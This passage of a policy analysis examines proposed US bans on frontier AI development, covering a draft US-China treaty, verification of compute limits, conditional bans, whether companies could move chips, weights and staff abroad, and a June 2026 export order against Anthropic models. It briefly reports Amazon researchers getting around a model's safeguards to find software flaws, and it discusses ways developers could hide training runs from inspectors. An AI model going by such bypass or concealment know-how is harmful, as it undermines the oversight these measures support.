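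S. 4214 would stop the building, so China could narrow the gap in compute as well as in models. The Sanders–Casar bill would let it continue, though companies that could no longer train frontier models might order fewer chips. Export policy could matter even more. Alexander cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China could reduce America's compute advantage from 10–30 times to about twice. Anthropic also considers the democracies' lead in compute substantial, but concludes that they should use it to stay ahead.

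### Bargaining after stopping first

A country that has already stopped has less to offer in a negotiation. China would already have the American restraint it might otherwise have made concessions to get, and it could continue development during the talks. One reply is that the United States would still control its chip exports and could start again. An offer to stay stopped if China joins, and to resume if it refuses, would give China some reason to join as long as the United States could resume with far more compute than China has.

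The Sanders–Casar bill is poorly suited to this kind of bargaining. As Marcus points out, only another act of Congress could undo its permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause on less powerful systems would end when a domestic department was ready, whatever China did. A president could not threaten to lift the ban or promise to extend the pause without Congress.

Even with more flexible terms, a government that stopped because it thought superintelligence would be uncontrollable could not convincingly threaten to build it. It could more believably threaten to build less powerful systems, but for superintelligence, supporters have to hope that the halt persuades Beijing of the danger. Barnett and Scher admit that past agreements give only limited reason for hope, because the technologies that states have agreed to restrict often had modest short-term benefits, while those of AI are likely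 to be very large.

### Starting again

Congress could lift a ban quickly, but rebuilding a frontier laboratory would take longer. The weights and code would survive a long halt, but the people with the unwritten know-how might change fields or emigrate. ControlAI says several former employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have already returned to China to work at technology companies or co-found AI start-ups. If a ban led more researchers to do the same, it would make it harder for the United States to restart and help China catch up sooner.

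Laboratories could stay open during a halt. Companies would still have existing models to sell, secure and repair, and the Sanders–Casar pause would let them train new systems below 10²⁵ operations. Many engineers could therefore stay with their employers, and the country would lose much less expertise in a one-year pause than in a ten-year one.

Marcus favours a rule, worded by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, that would also make a restart easier. It would allow developers to build more capable and autonomous systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems. Companies would have a reason to keep their safety teams together, and they could resume without a vote in Congress. But they could not restart merely because China was about to overtake them.

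## The case that only a matched and verified stop would hold

A ban could instead make American restraint depend on China's. Supporters of this approach argue that a national ban will hold only if both countries stop on the same terms and each can check that the other has stopped. They disagree about how much to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt that might last for decades, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to delay superintelligence by about ten years. The heads of the leading AI companies want slower progress and reject a halt.

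### Why one side's restraint may depend on the other's

Suppose the American and Chinese governments must each choose whether to stop or continue. If each would most like to continue while the other stops, and would least like to stop alone, continuing is the better choice whatever the other does. Both therefore continue, even if both would have preferred a joint stop, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A ban in one country leaves the other with the same reason to continue. A joint stop with inspections removes some of that reason, because if one government secretly resumed, the other would resume too once inspectors found out. If inspectors took three months to discover the cheating, the cheating government would gain a head start of about three months, plus the time the other side took to restart.

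The problem is easier if both governments believe that nobody could control superintelligence, because neither would then expect to gain by building it first. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes the harder case, calling the incentive to cheat "enormous" because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

### What the companies asked for in 2026

Anthropic's report was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. By May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software. Anthropic wanted the world to be able to pause, but thought a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would trigger the pause,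 what would lift it and who would judge disputes. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. It said that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

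Amodei's September essay went further. In January, he had still thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. The essay called for outside evaluators to have the kind of access a company's employees have, much as some banks have supervisors working inside them. It also called for companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed that the pace should slow, according to Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that this took nine hours.

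The companies' position supports the claim that restraint has to be mutual, but it does not extend to a matched ban. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he proposed that American law set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The proposals for an actual stop come from outside the companies.

### How the draft agreement would work

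The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Their agreement would therefore start with those two countries, which would control its executive council. It would then bring in as many others as possible, using shared access to AI infrastructure as an inducement and sanctions where necessary.

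The agreement would divide new training runs into three bands:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer needs approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train without permission.

The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause. It is below the amount of computation used to train some models that people can already download, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train another R1 from scratch. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods can produce more capable systems with the same amount.

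To enforce these limits, the coalition would first find the chips. Governments would require owners to report them and check the reports against sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. The coalition would also track new chips from the few factories able to make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A cluster of that size would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴, at the working speed assumed earlier for an H100. An unmonitored cluster could enter the middle band fairly easily, but could not reach the ceiling in a useful time unless its owner linked it to others.

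Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the monitored sites. Their main job would be to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work, allowing fewer inspections and more freedom for harmless uses.

Counting chips cannot stop someone from inventing a more efficient training method, so the agreement would also forbid some research. Scher and colleagues point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research and want the AI restrictions to be as narrow as possible. The research restrictions would be the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a researcher can develop an idea without a large data centre.

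The response to a breach depends on the tools the parties have built by then. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes the ordinary response in the literature as sanctions by other states or referral to the United Nations Security Council. It also describes a stronger option, in which each party holds a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding the key. Without such keys, Finke expects a great power to comply mainly to protect its reputation.

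### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, instead recommends that the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan includes pausing frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor, but it also projects rapid economic growth as more data centres put AI to work.

The draft treaty mainly limits training and monitors chips. Plan A, as readers discussed it under the AI Futures Project's announcement, would let the supply of computing power grow but slow the search for better training methods and make research ideas public. Publication would help each government see what the other's developers knew, but it would also give new methods to anyone outside the agreement.

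One reader proposed the reverse, limiting advanced research to people with security clearances and having the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it in secret. Under either arrangement, somebody could still find a way to build superintelligence with few chips.

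Some readers also took Plan A to assume that the treaty would eventually collapse. In that case, the plan would succeed only if safety research had advanced far enough by then. Because data centres would have kept growing, the two countries could resume the race with far more computing power than they had when they stopped. The draft treaty carries less of this risk but gives up more of AI's benefits. The AI Futures Project calls it Plan S and regards it as a serious alternative.

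### The national law inside the treaty

A treaty of either kind would need national laws to bind companies. Under the draft agreement, Congress would have to prohibit training runs above the ceiling, create a licence for the middle band, require owners to declare their chips, restrict some research and give foreign inspectors a right of entry. China would have to impose equivalent rules on its own developers. A national ban is therefore part of what a treaty would require, and a country can pass one before the treaty exists.

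AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. Many of the same measures could later support an international agreement. The Sanders–Casar pause would need changes first, because it would permit training runs up to ten times larger than the draft treaty allows.

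### Bans with conditions

A conditional ban either takes effect or lapses depending on what rivals verifiably do. Anthropic's promise to pause if others did is of the first kind. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, proposes something close to the second in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

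| Type of ban | During negotiations | If China verifiably stops | If China refuses or cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | The United States has stopped | Both have stopped | The United States stays stopped until Congress repeals the ban |
| Takes effect when China stops | The United States continues | Both stop | The United States continues or resumes |
| Lapses if China does not stop | The United States has stopped | Both have stopped | The United States resumes |

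A ban that waits for China preserves the American lead, but it gains no time. If each country passed such a law and waited for the other to move, neither would stop, so the two would need to agree on a starting date. A ban that begins at once gains time but gives China a reason to prolong the talks while its companies catch up. Congress could limit that risk with a deadline. If Scher and colleagues are right that the American lead is worth about six months, the deadline would have to come sooner.

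The second form would also fix a weakness in the Sanders–Casar bill as a bargaining tool. If the law said when the ban would lapse, American negotiators could threaten to resume development without needing a vote in Congress.

The burden of proof matters as much as the condition. A ban that lapses unless officials can prove that China has stopped would probably not last long, because proving that no secret project exists is nearly impossible, while one that continues until officials can prove that China is cheating might last too long. Congress would have to decide which error it feared more and who would judge whether China had complied. A president under industry pressure might declare a breach on thin evidence, and a joint commission with Chinese members might never agree that a breach had occurred.

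### Could anyone verify it in time?

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Goldstein doubts that a verified pause is achievable and takes several of the reasons from Anthropic's own report. The inspection systems for earlier arms treaties took decades to build, and Anthropic admits that "we don't have that long". Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Verification would have to cover every serious developer in the world and would need the cooperation of the companies that design and make the chips.

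Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training is practical to monitor because it still needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They propose building the agreement in stages. Inspectors could be placed in known data centres without waiting for new hardware. They warn that delay makes monitoring harder as chips spread and supply chains loosen.

Even so, inspectors would have to be very thorough. China has about one million H100-equivalents, on the estimate given earlier. If it hid 1 per cent of them, those 10,000 chips could complete a run at the treaty's ceiling in about three days, and one ten times larger in a month. A single run of that size might not produce anything better than today's best models, but a government that also kept working on training methods in secret could get more from each run. Verification therefore seems much more likely to detect a huge new project than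 a small one using hidden chips. How long that is good enough depends on how quickly training methods improve.

Goldstein's last objection is that China is unlikely to cooperate and has largely used its interest in safeguards to blunt the American advantage. Dodge and Hochberg expected Beijing to exempt its own companies. The draft treaty is designed for this kind of distrust. It would let the United States and China each gather its own evidence, so American officials would not have to rely on Chinese courts or an international body's assurances. That would make cheating riskier, but it cannot compel Beijing to sign. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and Semafor likens Plan A's account of world leaders setting aside their interests to a fairy tale.

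### A condition that may never be met

An AI company can gain from supporting a slowdown that never happens, because it looks responsible while it continues to grow. The AI news site gentic.news calls the companies' insistence on global coordination a "de facto hedge", because the companies know the conditions are unlikely to be met. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports a related complaint about the July statement, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

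Anthropic invites particular suspicion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Quartz reports that it had also retreated from an earlier promise to halt development if conditions became dangerous, and had attributed the change to a political climate that now put national competitiveness ahead of precaution.

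The companies' best reply is that a firm that stops alone falls behind less cautious rivals, whatever its motives. Anthropic has also taken on one burden without waiting for anyone else, by bringing in embedded evaluators. Puel considers its unilateral steps modest but the first by any AI laboratory. Evaluators can report on how a company works, but their presence does not oblige it to stop. The companies would better show their sincerity by supporting a law that bound them once a measurable condition was met.

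### How the stop would end

Earlier treaties are little help in deciding when to lift an AI ban. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment and found none that listed conditions for ending it once it had succeeded. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Each way of ending an AI agreement has a drawback. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and companies could spend the years before it preparing to restart. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might reject its conclusions. Waiting for a period without AI accidents would give anyone who wanted to prolong the ban a reason to stage an accident.

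Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the limit on training. These would have to address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. That timetable fits Plan A better than it fits a halt meant to last for decades.

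A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and began to build, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

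American law would have to follow the treaty's timetable. If Congress made its ban permanent, Chinese developers would be free to resume work as soon as the treaty ended, while American companies would have to wait for Congress to repeal the ban.

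## Could the barred companies leave?

To escape an American ban, a frontier AI company would have to move its chips, money, model weights and staff beyond the US government's control. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that a president could easily prevent this under existing law. The argument is strong for chips and money, but weaker for staff and for work that a company has already started building up abroad.

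### The two laws a president could use

The Export Administration Regulations are the Commerce Department's licensing rules for exports, including exports of advanced AI chips. The rules apply even without a sale, so a company that ships its own chips to its own building in another country is exporting them.

Commerce can change these rules quickly. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, states in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that the law lets it do so without first asking for public comment. Commerce can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking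 equipment to China.

The second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, is the basis of many American sanctions. It applies when the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The president may then freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Redwood Research expects that the loss of frontier AI to another country would count as such a threat, because the phrase has historically been interpreted broadly. A recent court ruling against Trump's tariffs limited the president's powers under the act, but tariffs are taxes, and the act was written to let presidents block transactions.

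Breaking either law can lead to prison. Neither requires a new vote in Congress, whereas seizing a company would.

### Chips

Chips would be the hardest thing to move. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The estimate is based on the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity that OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from its reported spending gives a similar figure. The median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by then is about 660,000 H100-equivalents. To leave secretly with its computing power, OpenAI would have to smuggle about 2.6 times that amount. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, and at 3,000 H100-equivalents per shipment, OpenAI would need nearly 570 shipments.

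Because OpenAI rents almost all its chips, it would also have to persuade companies such as Microsoft and Oracle to send their hardware abroad and risk prosecution. Google and Meta own chips, but they would have to move far larger businesses.

A company could instead abandon its old chips and buy new ones. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, today's chips would provide a ninth of the total in two years, and their location would matter much less. Redwood Research replies that chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply the company.

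Export controls could stop OpenAI from moving its business but still fail to stop a small, determined breakaway group from assembling enough chips for one forbidden run. At the working speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, and smugglers have already moved more than six times that many.

### Money

A company that left in defiance of the government would lose its American bank accounts and investors. Redwood Research argues that the company would also lose access to almost every major international bank, because those banks want to keep doing business in the United States. Paying salaries would become difficult. Shipping companies and advisers that helped with the move would face penalties.

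Finding new investors on this scale would be hard. American venture capital investment was about $340 billion in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe. The sovereign wealth funds of the Gulf states could fund a frontier laboratory, but they have large investments in the United States that a president could freeze.

Founders and employees could probably still leave with their private savings. Redwood Research accepts this, but thinks a company left with only those people and their savings would lose its place at the frontier unless it had been extremely far ahead.

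### The June 2026 order

The government used export control law against a frontier developer in June 2026, after Redwood Research had published its analysis. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber security partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent it a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

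Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

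The order took effect immediately and needed little preparation. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of Commerce's export control office later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review. The Miami Herald reports that the letter included a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and it cites an expert's view that Commerce had never used this particular power before.

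Its legal basis was much less certain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not involve an export, because the user receives answers but never sees the weights or the code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but its rules do not treat software as source code merely because someone could laboriously reverse engineer it.

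The emergency powers act would not have been a safer choice. An exception in it, the Berman Amendment, bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and a court might decide that this term covers a model or its answers.

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

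The episode supports Redwood Research's prediction that a president would act quickly. It also shows that a company may obey a doubtful order for 18 days rather than risk prosecution while it waits for a judge. A ban meant to last for years would give companies time to challenge it in court. But the government's position in June was weakest where it tried to control remote use, and moving a company abroad would be much closer to an ordinary export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls model weights "the cleanest fit" for these powers.

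### Model weights

An employee could copy a model's weights to a server in another country. Redwood Research says that taking the weights abroad would be illegal, and that investigators would probably notice if a highly capable model appeared somewhere without a long training run first.

The first of these claims is doubtful unless the government acts beforehand. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So in December 2026 an American company could probably send its weights to a subsidiary in London without a licence.

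Commerce could close this gap with a letter, but only if it sent it before the weights left. A bill that spent months in Congress would give companies warning. A president who supported the ban could restrict exports of weights while Congress was still debating the bill.

A company could also get its weights abroad by publishing them, since the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A company would normally hesitate to give away its most valuable product, but it would have less to lose if a permanent ban were about to stop it from developing a successor.

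A ban on publication might also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption code and won before a federal appeals panel, but the court later withdrew that opinion and the government settled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, as Lawfare recounts. Weights are harder to classify because people cannot read them as they read code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it an open question whether they are protected. A court would probably be more willing to protect a company that published its weights than one that quietly sent them to a foreign office.

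### Staff

American law does not generally stop people from emigrating or working for a foreign company. Redwood Research replies that researchers who left without chips, money or weights could not compete with the companies still in the United States. Mistral AI's history is some evidence for this. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded it in Paris in 2023, and it became a successful company without catching up with the American leaders.

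However, Mistral was chasing competitors that kept improving, while a firm founded abroad during a ban would have a fixed target. Staff who emigrated might therefore accomplish more during a long ban than Mistral's founders have without one.

Export law does cover some of what people know. Under the "deemed export" rule, passing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in California. Since October 2022, Americans have also needed a licence to help make certain advanced chips in China. Congress could apply a similar restriction to Americans who work on frontier AI anywhere abroad.

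People who are not American would be much harder to restrain. Up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. Many may since have become citizens or permanent residents, so the number who could simply go home is smaller. But extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A country that had not banned frontier AI would have little reason to send a researcher back for developing it.

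### Slower ways out

A company could leave gradually, by building up its foreign operations for years before a ban and shifting more work to them as a ban became likely.

OpenAI already has a base of this kind in the Gulf. The plan for Stargate UAE, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi announced in 2025, includes one gigawatt of capacity, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Those 200 megawatts are about a tenth of the total capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and the whole gigawatt would be about half. OpenAI expects to have more than ten gigawatts by 2027, so Abu Dhabi would hold only a small part of its computing power. Redwood Research believes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, though it found no good estimates of where each frontier company does its computing.

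American policy makes some foreign expansion easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia. A company that moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape a ban would lose the exemption unless it kept an American parent, in which case it would remain subject to American law.

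Chips already at the foreign site are a bigger problem. The US government could punish the owner and refuse to supply more chips, but it could not switch off the data centre without the host government's help. An ordinary ban on exporting weights might not cover a new model trained there, because its weights would never have been in the United States. The parent company could also try to sell the subsidiary to foreign investors before the ban began. A president could block the sale under the emergency powers act if officials recognised its purpose in time.

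A few researchers leaving each month, or one more data centre abroad, would attract far less attention than a sudden departure and be less likely to provoke a response. Redwood Research compares the sudden departure of a frontier company to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, which would alarm the public and force the president to act. Redwood Research still expects a backlash against a gradual move, and separating a company from American banks and cloud providers would take a long time.

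The company would also need a host willing to resist American pressure. Canada and most European countries depend heavily on American trade and technology. Washington has used such leverage before, for instance when it threatened to penalise European companies that didn't comply with its sanctions on Iran. But its recent behaviour gives other countries a reason to want their own AI developers. Soon after the June order, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". A government that wanted to depend less on the United States might welcome the barred company's researchers.

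### Manus

The best-known recent case of an AI company leaving a country under political pressure is that of Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. Manus began in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more.

Beijing responded after the company had left. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April China's economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

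Manus could move easily because it built its product largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and did not need as many chips as a frontier laboratory. Its case is better evidence about small firms than about OpenAI or Google. It also shows that a foreign headquarters offers limited protection while founders travel home or do business there. An American president could put similar pressure on a company's money and contracts, but would have much less freedom to confine citizens who faced no criminal charge.

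### Threats to leave

AI companies have previously hinted at leaving when governments proposed rules they disliked. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, but would "cease operating" there if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the law in 2024, with duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed and opened more European offices. The threat was mainly to withdraw products from the European market, since most of OpenAI's research was in California.

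OpenAI gave a milder warning in 2024, when it opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, saying it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs away. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The officials allowed a revised restructuring the following month, and the company stayed. The leading developers also stayed after California passed a narrower safety law, SB 53, that year.

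These episodes are a reason to discount a company's threat to leave over ordinary regulation. They are weaker evidence about a ban, because none of the rules would have closed the company's main business. Moving from California to Texas would also have been far easier than moving abroad, because the currency, banks and export rules would have stayed the same.

### Evidence from environmental rules

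Economists have studied for decades whether stricter pollution rules drive factories away. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties under stricter Clean Air Act requirements with other counties. Between 1972 and 1987, the more strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs may have moved to other counties, so the figure doesn't measure how many left the country.

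Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) found that the same law led the American multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by about 5 per cent and their foreign output by about 9 per cent. A review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017), *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, found that the effects of environmental rules on trade and location tend to be small compared with those of other factors, such as transport costs and access to customers.

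A ban on frontier AI could prompt a much larger move abroad than pollution rules did. Pollution rules raise production costs, which a firm can often absorb, but a ban would stop a developer from doing its main work at home at all. However, a government could also deter AI companies from leaving by freezing their bank accounts, which it did not do to manufacturers that opened factories in Mexico. The environmental studies therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI companies would leave, though they do suggest that companies expand abroad more readily than they abandon their home country.

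### Would the government want to stop them?

All of this assumes a government that banned frontier AI would also want to keep the companies from leaving. Redwood Research draws its evidence of political will mostly from leaders who want the United States to win the AI race. It cites the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called AI dominance a "national security imperative". A government that had banned frontier AI would need a different motive for keeping the companies, such as fear that superintelligence would be dangerous wherever someone built it.

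The president's attitude would matter most, because the president controls both main legal tools. If Congress passed a ban over a president's objections, the president could enforce it at home and still license chip exports to Abu Dhabi. Trump's administration has already allowed sales of advanced chips to China, which some critics take as a sign that commercial interests would prevail again. Redwood Research answers that the profits from chip sales stay in the United States and that Washington can stop the sales later, but would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

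Congress could reduce this uncertainty by writing the exit controls into the ban. The export clause in S. 4214 would do so for hardware, but the summary of the Sanders–Casar bill contains nothing as specific.

The reason for the ban would also affect how hard officials tried to stop companies from moving abroad. Voters who supported a data centre moratorium because of their electricity bills might not object if the same company built in Norway.

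## Could the ban be enforced at home?

A government enforcing a ban on frontier development could most easily check companies on its own soil. Its officials could search offices, subpoena cloud providers and question staff under oath. They would still have to find the forbidden work and prove that the law covered it. If the ban lasted a long time, they would have to keep doing this as training became cheaper.

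### What inspectors could see

A company could hardly hide a training run near the current frontier. OpenAI's data centres have roughly 1.1 kilowatts of capacity for each H100-equivalent. A month-long run of 10²⁶ operations needs 100,000 H100s, which would require about 110 megawatts at that ratio. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion, which implies about $4.5 billion for a 110-megawatt site. Utilities, lenders and equipment suppliers would have records of the site.

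Officials could also trace new chips from the few factories that make them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. A developer that rented its chips would also appear in the records of cloud companies, which track how many chips each customer uses and for how long.

However, the company that uses the chips often does not own them. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift towards leases, joint ventures and special-purpose companies that separate use from ownership. S. 4214 would count connected sites under common ownership as a single data centre, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026), but a developer can rent from several unrelated owners. Enforcers would have to add up each developer's use across all its suppliers.

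Training runs near the Sanders–Casar threshold would be harder to notice. The 10,000 H100s needed to reach it in a month would use about 11 megawatts. A thousand H100s would take nearly ten months and use about 1.1 megawatts, which is no more than a large hospital might use. Electricity records alone would probably not reveal such a site, so officials would need to know who had bought the chips. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

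Better methods of spreading one training run across many small sites would make the ban harder to enforce. The government could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or by asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Barnett warns that monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive and that a competent adversary might defeat the traffic checks.

### Work that resembles ordinary use

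Inspectors inside a known data centre would have to tell training from ordinary use, as they would under the draft treaty. This is becoming harder because much of the computation in the later stages of training, when the model's answers are graded, is the same as answering a customer's request. According to Barnett, tools for telling the two apart automatically have not advanced beyond prototypes. Until they do, the government would have to rely on resident inspectors and company logs.

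The law would also have to specify whether further training of an existing model is counted separately or added to the model's earlier training. Suppose a company used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model before the ban and then uses another 10²⁴ to improve it. If the law counts only the new training, the improvement uses a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold, and the company can repeat it every month. If the law counts the total, even a small safety repair is illegal without special permission. Counting the total would be much harder to evade, but the regulator would have to approve repairs quickly.

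Research is even harder to police. Barnett argues that governments would need to restrict some AI research for a halt to last more than a few months, and suggests regular interviews with researchers. Relatively few people can now advance the frontier, so officials could plausibly keep track of them. But if AI systems can do the research themselves, officials will learn much less from interviewing people. An inspector might not be able to distinguish a model designing a better training method from any other model writing code.

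### How fast a compute cap weakens

Better methods weaken a fixed compute cap. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of *k* each year, then after *n* years a run of *C* operations can do what once took *C* × *k*ⁿ.

One way to estimate *k*, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to find the first model that reached a given ability and then look for later models that reached it with less computation. The results vary enormously, partly because developers often keep their training computation secret. After reviewing the published estimates, the author of Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Applied to a cap of 10²⁵ operations, those figures give the following results:

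| Value of *k* | What a capped run matches after one year | After three years | Time to match a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 10 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 2 years |
| 50 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 years |

To keep forbidding the same abilities, the government would have to divide the cap by *k* every year. If *k* is 10, a cap of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 10²² after three years, a total that two ordinary AI servers could reach in under three weeks. Inspectors who started by watching a few dozen large sites would have to track individual servers.

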